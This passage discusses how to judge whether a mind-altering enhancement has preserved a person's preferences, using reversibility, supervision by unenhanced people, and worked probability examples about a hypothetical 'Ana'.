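Doctors and patients already decide about changes to the mind on evidence much weaker than proof. Better evidence of the same kind might be enough for modest enhancements.

Being able to reverse a change helps show what caused an effect, as it did for the Johnny Cash fan. It also limits the damage, provided that someone wants to go back. Nesov's argument implies that the enhanced person may not want to, so they should not decide alone unless they can do so with the change switched off, as the manic patient in the Netherlands did. Some effects would remain after the change was reversed, such as the debts and habits of a person who had spent a year as an enthusiastic gambler.

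People who have not had the enhancement could hold the power to reverse it. They would provide the correction towards the original preferences that the drift model needs, but they may not understand what they are judging. If enhanced Ana gives up her career for reasons they can't follow, she may have seen something they missed or may have stopped caring about her work. She could probably also persuade them, given how persuasive chatbots already are. Letting each version of Ana supervise the next, as in Christiano's small steps, would narrow the gap in ability, but small drifts could then add up unless the original Ana kept a veto.

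It also helps to ask Ana for her opinion both before and after the operation. Her approval afterwards is weak evidence on its own if she would be nearly as likely to approve with changed preferences, since she would be judging by the new ones. For example, using invented figures, if the operation has a 50% chance of preserving her preferences, and she has a 95% chance of approving if it does and an 80% chance if it doesn't, her approval raises the probability that it preserved them only to about 54%. The judgement of an unenhanced copy who has spent a month with the enhanced one could be much stronger evidence. If that copy would approve 90% of the results that preserved Ana's preferences and 30% of those that didn't, the copy's approval would raise the probability from 50% to 75%.

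Direct tests of preference have a similar limit. Suppose researchers describe possible lives by thirty yes-or-no features, as before, pick 1,000 pairs at random, and find that the two copies of Ana agree about every pair. They could then be 95% confident that the copies disagree about fewer than 0.3% of all pairs. But there are over 500 quadrillion pairs, so there could still be more than a quadrillion disagreements. Most might be trivial. But an enhanced Ana with a great deal of power would be looking for the best future she could bring about, not choosing between random pairs of lives, and that search could lead her to the options on which she and the original disagree.

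A person can even approve of a change both before and after it and still have lost something important. Suppose a drug improves Ana's concentration but gradually makes her indifferent to her brother. She agrees to take it to concentrate better, not foreseeing the other effect. A year later she is pleased with her work and doesn't miss him. Tests of patience and risk-taking show no change. Her brother would notice that she had stopped calling him, so researchers studying the drug's effects would be wise to ask him too.
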